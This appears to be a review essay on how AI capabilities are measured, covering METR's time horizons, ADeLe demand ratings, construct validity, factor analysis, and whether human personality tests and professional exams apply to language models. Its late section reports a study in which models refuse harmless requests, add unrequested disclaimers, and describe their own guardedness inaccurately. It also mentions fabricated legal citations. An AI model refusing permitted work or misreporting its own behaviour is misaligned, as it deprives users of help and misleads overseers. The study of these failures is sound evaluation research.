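A METR researcher replied that the project's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and expected steady or slightly accelerating growth to fit the whole period best. When the critic added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, though all fitted poorly around a change of pace in the middle. Steady doubling is the simplest description of the results, but a forecast several years ahead depends mostly on which curve the forecaster already believed in.

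The critic also argued that METR's 80 percent horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model solves a typical one-hour task 80 percent of the time, an easy one 95 percent and a hard one 40 percent. If the three kinds are equally common, it averages about 72 percent, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. METR's researchers answered that they fit their curve to all the tasks at each length, so it already reflects the hard ones. The critic accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong. A statistician who works with METR, however, built a similar model and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's, so the 80 percent figure is much less settled than the 50 percent one.

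### Rating what a task demands

The time a task takes people can't explain why a model fails at it. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* points out that systems that handle advanced mathematics may struggle with the video game Pokémon. It would help to know which part of the game is too hard for them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the demands of each test item separately. Its ADeLe collection has more than 16,000 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

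The language model GPT-4o rated every item from 0 to 5 on 18 rubrics. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and recognising which information is relevant. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the item is and its "volume", the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. METR's scale uses only human working time, which is one of the 18 rubrics in ADeLe.

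Each level corresponds to a fixed size of group needed for a 95 percent chance that at least one person gets the item right. The intended size is 100 people at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. By the 3/n rule, this means about 3 in 100 people could answer a level 2 item and about 3 in 1,000 could answer a level 3 item.

The 18 ratings are the item's demand profile. To turn demand profiles into a model's ability profile, Zhou and colleagues take one rubric at a time:

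1. At each level, they keep only items on which no other demand is higher.
2. They calculate how often the model gets those items right.
3. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50 percent.

If a model gets 65 percent of the level 3 items right and 35 percent of the level 4 items, its ability on that rubric is about 3.5.

The first step avoids mistaking a weakness in one skill for a weakness in another. A question about population had a demand of 2 for recognising relevant information and at most 1 for every other skill, so it counts as a level 2 test of recognising relevant information. Another question also had a 2 for this skill but a 3 for attention. Zhou and colleagues exclude it from the level 2 test because a model that got it wrong might have failed on attention.

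The scores do not fully separate the abilities. If a model fails an item rated 3 for both logic and knowledge of chemistry, its scores for both abilities fall. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be poorly calibrated when demands tend to occur together. Items with a single demand would avoid this problem, but they are rare.

A model's ability profile depends only on its own answers and the item ratings, whereas in item response theory a new generation of models can change every estimate. Zhou and colleagues see these shifting estimates as a serious drawback when models improve every few months.

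Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports profiles for 15 models. Knowledge scores depended strongly on a model's size and training. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic, abstraction, and inferring what people think and want.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

An ordinary item response analysis can't predict whether a model will succeed on a new task, because it has no difficulty estimate for an item that no model has answered. With ADeLe, an evaluator can have the new item's demands rated before any model answers it. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model on the demand profiles of past items and the model's results on them.

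Microsoft reports about 88 percent accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed on new tasks. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeed. If a model gets 80 percent of the items right, a predictor that always forecasts success is 80 percent accurate.

The alternative is a black-box predictor, which forecasts success from features of the question that people can't readily interpret. For example, researchers trained a small language model to predict where a larger one will fail, and it identified nearly half of the failures. Zhou and colleagues write that such predictors generally do badly on kinds of task they weren't trained on, whereas theirs still works well because the same 18 demands apply to any text task. Microsoft also reports that ADeLe beat traditional methods. The developers made this comparison themselves, but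 the explanation is plausible. A predictor that has learned which words appear in hard chemistry questions has little useful information about a law exam, while a rating for logical reasoning means the same in both subjects.

### Quick for people and hard for models

A specialist might answer a question in 30 seconds because she knows an obscure fact about a chemical compound. A scale based on her working time would place the question among the easiest tasks. ADeLe would give it a low score for volume but perhaps a 4 for knowledge of natural science. An evaluator would then expect a model with an ability of 2.5 on that knowledge rubric to fail because it lacks the required knowledge.

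Both methods handle making coffee less well. METR estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about 2 minutes, while its horizon on software tasks was about 2 hours. With a slope of 0.6, the software curve would predict a 92 percent chance of success on a two-minute task, but the model's actual chance of making coffee is about 50 percent. METR addresses this by measuring a separate horizon for each field. For computer tasks that depend on vision, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

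BRIDGE would make the opposite mistake. If most models failed to make coffee, it would assign the task a high difficulty and convert that difficulty into hours of human work.

ADeLe's first version covers only text and has no rubric for vision or for moving objects by hand, though Zhou and colleagues expect to add demands for images and robots. If the new rubrics also set levels by how many people can do a task, picking up a cup would be rated close to 0 because almost any adult can do it, however difficult it is for a machine. The levels would have to reflect difficulty for machines instead, and they would need revising as machines improved.

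## Whether a benchmark measures the ability it names

ADeLe describes what each question demands, but most benchmarks only report a single score under the name of an ability, such as "mathematical reasoning". Suppose a model gets 90 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Someone could take this to mean that it will solve about 90 percent of similar problems, that it can do school mathematics, or that it can reason logically. The claim about logic needs much more evidence than the claim about similar problems.

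Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the ability in question. The US associations for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME) jointly publish *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect because a test can support one interpretation of its scores and not another. For example, GSM8K could be a good measure of school arithmetic but a poor measure of logic.

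Some theorists treat validity as a property of the test, which they consider valid if differences in the ability cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, consider the two views of validity compatible, because the theorists' view is about what has to be true for a test to measure something, while the other is about what an evaluator has to show before drawing a conclusion.

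AERA, APA and NCME list five kinds of evidence. An evaluator needs the kinds that her claim depends on, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another:

- Content: whether the items cover the ability. GSM8K needs only basic arithmetic and asks for no proofs, so it covers a small part of mathematics.
- Response processes: whether examinees reach their answers in the way the claim assumes. A model that favours the first option because of its position doesn't.
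- Internal structure: whether results on different items go together as the claim implies. If MMLU measures one general ability, models that do well on its physics questions should also do well on its law questions.
- Relations to other measures: whether the score agrees with what it ought to agree with. METR tested this when it asked maintainers whether they would accept fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests.
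- Consequences: whether using the score has the intended effect, and whether any harm comes from a fault in the test. A developer who chose models by items like AIR-Bench's "bird" question would get models that are worse at slang, not safer ones.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark developers provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search, a language model and finally human readers narrowed these to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each paper.

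- 78.2 percent of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure. Only about half of those definitions were widely accepted, so roughly 41 percent of all the papers gave a definition that most researchers would agree with.
- 53.4 percent offered some evidence of construct validity.
- 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

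The lack of statistical analysis makes even simple claims hard to judge. A model that scores 80 percent on 250 questions has a margin of error of about 5 points, so a 2-point lead over another model could easily be due to chance.

The percentages are approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer, and on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.52 on a kappa-like scale. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

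In a worked example, Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics problems. Its developers also presented it as a way to probe "informal reasoning" and attributed its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logic. A model that fails a problem may therefore have misread it. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem needs, as ADeLe does.

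### How factor analysis works

Psychologists often use factor analysis to study a test's internal structure. It explains the correlations between many scores by a few abilities that nobody can observe directly, called factors. Each examinee's score on a test is a weighted sum of her abilities plus an error:

score = L₁ × ability 1 + L₂ × ability 2 + … + error

The weights, called loadings, show how strongly the test depends on each ability. The error covers everything peculiar to that test, such as confusing instructions.

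Suppose algebra and geometry tests depend only on mathematical ability, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, and a history test depends only on historical knowledge, with a loading of 0.9. All scores and abilities have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two tests of the same ability is then the product of their loadings, which for algebra and geometry is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the correlation between the two abilities is 0.5, the correlation between the algebra and history tests is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.41.

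The analyst starts with the correlations and looks for the loadings that best reproduce them. She wants tests of the same ability to correlate strongly with one another (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If algebra scores correlated as strongly with history scores as with geometry scores, she would have no reason to treat mathematical ability as separate. She also has to decide how many factors to allow and what to call them, because the calculation produces only numbers.

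### Separating ability from size

Factor analysis can mistake a shared cause for an ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, better readers tend to be faster runners because they are older. Size, measured in parameters, might similarly be a shared cause of language models' benchmark scores, since larger models do better at most things. Ilić and Gignac found a factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in models' benchmark results and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that this factor mostly reflected size.

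Kearns, one of the authors of the benchmark review, tested this in an Oxford master's thesis. The data were the results of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking which object is where after a series of swaps. Kearns changed the usual analysis in two ways. One was to let size influence each ability directly:

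ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Under this formula, growing from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds as much expected ability as growing from 10 billion to 100 billion. The remainder is the model's ability beyond what its size predicts.

The other change was to convert the scores, because they level off near 100 percent and near the rate expected from guessing:

converted score = log((score − guessing rate) / (1 − score))

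On two-option questions, where guessing gives 50 percent, a score of 75 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.39 and 97.5 percent becomes 2.94. A rise from 90 to 97.5 percent therefore counts for slightly more than a rise from 75 to 90.

With raw scores and no information about size, one factor dominated. With both changes, it gave way to two large factors and a smaller one. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had been a stand-in for size. However, Kearns also ran the analysis with converted scores and no size term:

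| Scores | Size included? | Share of the common variation behind the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Converted | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Converted | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor had already disappeared before size entered the analysis, so converting the scores must have split it. Size does matter, since the average correlation between the sets of questions fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed what size could predict, and including size improved two measures that weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity. But most of the correlation remained, and these results don't show that general ability is an illusion.

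The three factors are also hard to name. The second loads on logical deduction and recognising sarcasm, which few people would have grouped together beforehand. Kearns notes that a stricter study would specify the abilities first and then test whether the data fit them.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict results on questions left out of the analysis. For each set of questions, Kearns estimated abilities from the other 18 sets, used the weakest 80 percent of models to learn how those abilities related to the omitted set, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 3.561 for predictions from model size alone.

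The closest competing method, which Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024, had an error of 1.473. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for the most variation but doesn't separate out error specific to one test. A quirk in one test's format can therefore affect the ability estimates.

Kearns's method had a lower error on average, but it did better on only 12 of the 19 sets, and a result at least that good would happen by chance 18 percent of the time. Kearns reports that the difference in error isn't statistically significant. About 70 percent of that difference comes from one set, which tests working out when someone could have gone somewhere. Without that set, the average error is 0.89 for Kearns's method and 0.99 for the rival method. The thesis therefore offers a reasonable way to include size in factor analysis, but little evidence that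 the abilities it identifies are closer to the truth than those the rival method identifies.

### What makes MMLU questions hard

MMLU covers 57 subjects, and people often treat its overall score as a measure of general ability. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 questions by fitting the two-parameter curve of item response theory to the answers of 1,000 open models. They then tried to predict each question's difficulty from nine features of its text, including word rarity, the length of its chain of reasoning and the density of names.

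The nine features explained only 3.57 percent of the variation in difficulty, and a small language model that read the whole question and its options explained only about 13 percent. An MMLU question's difficulty evidently depends mostly on something other than how it is written, such as how obscure the required fact is.

Some features seemed to matter more in science and mathematics than in other subjects. After Paquin and Jain allowed for the similarity of questions within a subject, only one of these differences passed their strictest test. Questions with a higher density of names were harder in science and mathematics, but neither harder nor easier in other subjects.

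Paquin and Jain's results don't establish their conclusion that MMLU mainly measures how well models retrieve facts, not how well they reason. They compared science and mathematics questions with all the others, a division that doesn't separate reasoning from recall well. As they acknowledge, college biology needs a lot of recall, and formal logic is grouped with the non-science questions.

The models' abilities on the two sides were also highly correlated, at 0.965. Allowing for two abilities instead of one improved predictions of held-out answers, but on average only by about as much as raising a probability from 0.6000 to 0.6002. The overall score therefore orders most of these models much as a science score would, although the two abilities may still be distinct, since a model's size could raise both. The exceptions tended to be models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which did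 relatively better on science and mathematics. If more developers specialise their models in this way, the overall score will become less informative.

Paquin and Jain warn that 11 of the 50 best models overall were not among the 50 best at science and mathematics. They found that about 11 were also missing, on average, from the 50 best at randomly chosen groups of other subjects of similar size. A user who cares about one group of subjects should therefore look at the score for that group, whether or not those subjects involve more reasoning.

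### Passing without the ability, and failing with it

The simplest way for a model to pass a benchmark without having the ability is to have seen the questions in training. Bean and colleagues cite research in which models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to GSM8K's, probably because the originals were in the training data. Developers can also gradually fit their models to a popular benchmark without seeing its answers, by keeping whichever techniques raise the score. Testing models on new questions can reveal both problems.

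The choice of questions can also make a model look more capable than it is. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

Models may also use surface cues to answer questions. In the MMLU audit, questions were easier when the correct option resembled the question's wording more than the wrong options did. A model could use this resemblance to choose an answer without knowing the subject. The audit can't show that any model did so, because knowledge might also help more on those questions. An evaluator could check by rewriting the options to remove the resemblance and testing the models again.

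In the other direction, a model can have the ability and fail because of something else the task requires. In the review, 21.1 percent of benchmarks asked for at least some answers in a structured format such as JSON, which other programs can read. Suppose model A solves 80 percent of the problems but formats only 75 percent of its answers correctly, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. Model B solves 65 percent and always gets the format right:

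Model A: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 percent
Model B: 0.65 × 1.00 = 65 percent

The benchmark ranks B higher, although A is better at solving the problems. Complicated instructions can have a similar effect. Bean and colleagues note that such instructions hurt weaker models more, which exaggerates the gap between weak and strong models. They recommend testing the format separately and letting models try again after a formatting error.

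Whether a demand is incidental depends on the claim the score is used to support. If a company needs a model to pass its answers to another program, an answer that program can't read is a real failure, and 60 percent is the right figure for model A. Similarly, GSM8K's developers gave their own model a calculator, which makes sense if the score is meant to reflect reasoning but not if it is meant to reflect arithmetic skill.

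The multiple-choice format can create a pattern that looks like a finding about reasoning. Paquin and Jain found that stronger models lost more accuracy as science and mathematics questions required longer chains of reasoning, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and sensitivity to length. But a weak model already close to the 25 percent expected from guessing has little accuracy to lose. When they simulated answers with this lower limit and no real difference between models, the correlation was −0.90. When they accounted for guessing directly, only a small effect remained.

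### Whether prediction is enough

Machine learning made decades of progress with little concern for constructs. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes the usual method, in which researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, rank models on the test set, and let developers compete. If the ranking predicts which model will work best, an evaluator may see no need to ask what ability it reflects.

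Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that some claims need no construct. A company that wants to sort customers' emails can test a model on a random sample of them and expect about the same accuracy on the rest. This works as long as the model hasn't seen the sample, the sample is large enough, and future emails resemble past ones.

Model rankings on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a picture, have held up even when the images changed. When researchers rebuilt the test set, following the original method as closely as they could, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse but stayed in the same order. Rankings also carried over to quite different collections of images. This strongly supports the objection if the evaluator only wants to know which model is better.

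The scores themselves carried over badly, and they are hard to interpret as a measure of general image recognition. About a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label, but the answer key accepts only one. To compensate, the contest let models make five guesses. A model that labels a picture of a miniature schnauzer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the dog is sitting in a street. Deciding which answer is better requires some idea of what it means to recognise an image.

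Low scores also need interpretation. In a 2017 contest, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out at 15, using years of interviews with more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. This could mean that grades are inherently hard to predict, or that the interviews left out something important. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

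Constructs could be most useful for predicting results on unfamiliar tasks, because an evaluator has to decide which earlier tasks resemble the new one. The evidence that they help is mixed. ADeLe's ratings of what a task demands reportedly predict success on new kinds of task better than black-box methods. Kearns's factors had no clear advantage over principal components, which are not designed to separate ability from error.

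Laws and safety rules often depend on how capable a model is, not on whether it beats its competitors. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators may assess with benchmarks. Regulators can use a ranking to identify the most capable model, but they also need to know whether that model is capable enough to be dangerous.

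## Whether human tests keep their meaning when a machine takes them

Regulators and the public often want to know how a model compares with people, and giving it a test that people take seems the quickest way to find out. In 2023, OpenAI listed GPT-4's scores on university entrance tests and other exams alongside those of human candidates. Other researchers have given models IQ tests and personality questionnaires.

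Another way to borrow from human assessment is to apply the methods psychologists use to build tests, such as factor analysis and item response theory, to new tests written for models. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, covers both the human tests and these methods, so people who argue about "psychometrics for AI" may be arguing about different things.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave four models a questionnaire about online shopping and took the results as support for psychometric evaluation of models in general. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, want evaluators to give up human tests but would use psychometric methods to build the replacements. The failure of a personality questionnaire on models is no reason to abandon factor analysis, which researchers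 have often used to discover such failures.

### Equal traits and equal chances of each answer

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one test to groups with different languages or cultures. Measurement invariance is the property that a test relates to its construct in the same way in both groups. Sühr and colleagues use the definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

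X stands for the answers, ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the trait, y for a particular level of it, and g for the group. F describes how likely each answer is. The equation means that among people with the same level of the trait, the chance of each answer doesn't depend on their group.

Groups can still have different average scores when a test is invariant. If one group is more outgoing, it should score higher on a test of extraversion. Invariance fails when equally outgoing people from different groups answer differently, for example because a word in the question has another meaning in one group's dialect.

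To test for invariance, researchers usually assume a simple equation for each item:

answer = α + λξ + error

The intercept, α, is the average answer of someone with an average level of the trait (ξ = 0). The loading, λ, is how much the answer rises with each extra unit of the trait. Researchers estimate both in each group and compare them.

Suppose an item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8 for people, but an intercept of 3.6 and a loading of 0.1 for models. A model one unit below average on the trait will answer about 3.5. An evaluator who applies the human equation will solve 3.5 = 3 + 0.8ξ, where ξ is the trait level, and conclude that the model is about 0.6 units above average. Equal loadings alone, a condition called metric invariance, wouldn't prevent this kind of mistake, because a higher intercept raises a whole group's answers regardless of its members' trait levels.

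### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues begin by noting that psychologists choose a test's items and work out its scoring from the answers of a particular population. For one well-known personality inventory, that population was English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. Most psychologists would agree that scores may mean something else outside the population used to develop the test. For example, nobody would use the SAT, an American university entrance test, to assess young children.

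A language model doesn't belong to that population, so its answers may follow different equations. The trait may not apply to a model either, because psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

They conclude that a model's score doesn't measure the human trait until someone shows that the test works the same way for models. This puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the comparison, but it doesn't show that the test fails. Some tests work well in populations other than the one they were made for, so showing that a test fails for models also requires evidence from their answers.

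Sühr and colleagues give the example of the item "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. With standardised scores, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36 percent. When GPT-4 took the inventory 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6 percent. The item's loading on neuroticism, which it isn't supposed to measure, was almost as high, at 0.24.

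Running one model 100 times is more like asking one person the same questions 100 times than like asking 100 people. That person's answers would vary more with her mood than with her personality. A test could therefore show a low loading in those runs and still work well for comparing different models. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, but report that invariance also failed when researchers created variation in other ways, such as by telling a model to play different people. Lin cites further studies in which the human factor structure fitted models' answers poorly.

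### A model that always answers 5

A model can get a human-looking average score on a questionnaire even if its answers don't depend on the content of the questions. Suppose a model answers 5 ("strongly agree") to every item on a five-point scale of anxiety. For half the items, such as "I worry about things", agreement means more anxiety. The others, such as "I keep my cool", are reverse-scored, so an answer of 5 counts as 1. The model's average is (5 + 1) / 2 = 3. Human averages on one inventory range from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score looks like an ordinary person's.

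Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate a trait from a bias towards one end of the scale. If F is the average answer to the ordinary items, R is the average answer to the reverse-scored items before reversal, and 3 is the midpoint, then:

trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2
bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

| Who answers | F | R | Trait | Bias |
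|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always answers 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Model that always answers 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Very anxious person | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Slightly anxious person who tends to agree | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

The choice of items can also produce almost any profile. If only 30 percent of the items are reverse-scored, the model that always answers 5 averages 3.8 and appears rather anxious, and if none are, it averages 5.

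Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models, five of which chose the same answer for every item. Among the 20,993 people in the comparison sample, those who agreed more with the ordinary anxiety items agreed less with the reverse-scored ones, a correlation of −0.82, while among the models the correlation was +0.68. Across the inventory's five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models.

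These percentages compare variation from bias with variation from traits, so bias could also dominate because the models' traits are very similar. Developers may have trained them all towards the same helpful manner. In either case, differences between models' scores on the inventory will mostly reflect bias. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and matched the typical person on two traits.

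The same bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Cronbach's alpha is a common measure of how consistent the answers to different items are, and psychologists often want it above 0.7. On scales with few or no reverse-scored items, the models' alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced scales, where a habit of agreeing no longer makes the answers consistent, it fell to around zero or below. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in tasks where models chose between gambles, so replacing a questionnaire with a behavioural task doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

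### Reliable scores and what they predict

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave 18 models two personality inventories under 1,250 prompt variations, which combined 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

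The larger models trained to follow instructions gave consistent answers, and their results on the two inventories agreed. The average correlation between the inventories was 0.90 for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, but close to zero for models without that training. A tendency to agree with statements can't easily explain this consistency, because about half the items in the longer inventory, the same one Meyer and colleagues used, are reverse-scored.

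Serapio-García and colleagues looked at how one model's answers varied when it played many characters, while Meyer and colleagues compared models that were given no character. A model may be able to play an anxious person consistently without having a stable level of anxiety of its own.

Serapio-García and colleagues could also adjust the models' scores by describing a character with adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent" at nine levels of intensity. The scores changed with the level, and moving from the lowest to the highest changed Flan-PaLM 540B's scores by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4.

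They then tested whether the scores predicted anything outside the questionnaire. Four models wrote social media posts, and software rated the personality the posts expressed. These ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. But the same 2,250 descriptions of characters were used to produce both the questionnaire answers and the posts. Similarly, an actor playing an extremely talkative man would fill in a form and write a diary that matched closely without revealing anything about the actor. The descriptions also ranged from one extreme to the other, which tends to raise a correlation. The result shows that prompts control both kinds of text, but not whether the score of a model with no such prompt predicts how it will behave.

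Li and colleagues used a looser standard of prediction. Their 13 items asked whether Amazon's product recommendations were useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent intended to keep buying from Amazon. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama models each answered 500 times, and 248 people answered once each. Responses from every model except Llama 2 met the usual criteria for items meant to measure the same thing.

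To get varied answers, Li and colleagues started each run with a random answer to a random item, which the model could see as it continued. All 13 items were positively worded, so a model that tended to stay near the first answer, high in some runs and low in others, would give answers that agreed across items, whether or not they reflected an opinion about shopping.

The study used "predictive validity" to mean how well answers about usefulness and ease of use predicted answers about buying. The usefulness and ease answers explained 44 percent of the variation in the buying answers for GPT-4o and 60 percent for people. Both sets of answers came from the same form, and the models made no actual purchases. Ease of use had about three times as much weight as usefulness for people (0.65 against 0.22), while usefulness had more weight than ease of use in all four models. Li and colleagues still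 counted this as agreement with human results because every weight was positive and statistically significant.

Results have been worse when researchers compared test scores with models' behaviour outside the test. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and some correlations were negative, so a model with a better score could behave worse.

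A method from human psychology can still predict a model's behaviour, at least when the behaviour is close to what the test samples. Lin describes a measure adapted from the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's attitudes from how they pair words instead of asking about them. The adapted measure used a model's responses to 5,000 neutral words to estimate how positive or negative the model tended to be. The scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote.

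Sühr and colleagues' argument applies to comparisons between models and people. Without invariance, nobody can use a score to say that a model is as open-minded as the average adult. But a developer who only wants to know which of two models will write gloomier text doesn't need that comparison, only a score that predicts gloomy text.

### Professional exams

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported that the model had scored in about the top 10 percent on a simulation of the bar exam that American lawyers must pass to practise. Eric Martínez re-analysed the figure in 2024 and found that the comparison group appeared to include many people who were retaking the exam after failing it. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and about the 48th among those who passed.

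GPT-4 is now an old model, and its exact percentile matters little. The correction only made the comparison group fairer. It couldn't show whether a model that outscores most candidates would be as good a lawyer as they are, because that depends on which other abilities accompany a high score.

An exam covers a small sample of what a profession requires, which works for people because their skills tend to go together. Someone who has learned enough law to pass has usually also learned to look up a case before citing it. Roschelle points out in *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams* that researchers check this inference from the exam to wider skills by comparing people's results on different measures. A machine can take the exam without anyone having checked whether the inference holds for machines.

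The way exam developers choose questions makes the problem worse. As Roschelle explains, they try out questions on people and discard those that don't separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. A question that 99 percent of candidates get right gives only about 4 percent as much information about their ability as an equally discriminating question that half of them get right. Exams therefore tend to leave out skills that practically every candidate has, but a model may lack some of them.

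Citing only cases that exist may be one of these skills. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by an AI system. They present this as a risk of trusting a model because it passed a human exam. They don't show that the lawyers relied on exam scores, but the case illustrates a failing that a good score on legal questions wouldn't rule out.

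An exam result is still direct evidence that a model can answer that sort of question. A law firm could start from that result and separately test what is taken for granted in human candidates, such as whether the cited cases are real. The clinical examinations that AMIE took have a similar gap, because a consultation with an actor doesn't test other parts of a doctor's work.

Even on tests written for models, invariance can fail between two models as well as between models and people. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A model trained to do 10 percentage points better in law gains about 176 right answers, while one trained to improve as much in chemistry gains only about 30. The law model's overall score therefore rises almost six times as much, but that doesn't mean its general intelligence has improved six times as much.

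### New constructs for machines

*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping the methods of test construction but reconsidering what the tests should measure. Evaluators would identify constructs that explain how models perform, write items to measure them, and then check that the scores are reliable and predict what they should.

Constructs could come from experts or from patterns in models' results. Wang and colleagues cite a factor analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks that found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A human construct might need a new definition for models. Emotional intelligence, for example, could mean recognising and responding to people's emotions, without the self-awareness that psychologists include for humans. Evaluators would also have to drop some indicators. Quick thinking is often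 a sign of intelligence in people, but small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent. Lin similarly recommends "computational analogs", which have the same role in a theory as the human constructs but don't require a machine to work as a person does.

Better constructs may not help if evaluators measure them by asking models to describe themselves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces 300 questionnaire items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each model answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis gave five traits, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. All five were highly reliable, with an alpha of at least 0.93.

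Contreras then had the same models respond to 20 ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses for the five traits. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and these ratings was 0.09. For guardedness, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, although the margin of error included zero.

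Noise in the human ratings can't account for all of this. Contreras calculated that, given how consistent the ratings were, correlations could have reached 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. With only 25 models and 20 prompts, Contreras could still have missed moderate relationships for single traits.

For responsiveness, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. An evaluator who checked the questionnaire only against model judges could have concluded that it worked.

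This objection is serious for questionnaires but less serious for Wang and colleagues' proposal, which includes a check on whether scores predict outcomes. Contreras's questionnaire passed the reliability tests but failed that check. Evaluators could instead measure guardedness by sending a model varied harmless but suspicious-sounding requests and counting how many it refuses.

Wang and colleagues may also expect too much from constructs. They suggest that evaluators could confidently predict that a system would do well as a medical assistant, without testing it on specific tasks, if it excelled at communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving. Their evidence that constructs predict so widely comes mostly from people, such as studies in which cognitive ability predicted school grades. Assuming the same of a model is the kind of leap they criticise in others. Researchers would first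 have to show that models with high scores on those constructs do well at medical tasks, including tasks unlike the ones used to build the test.

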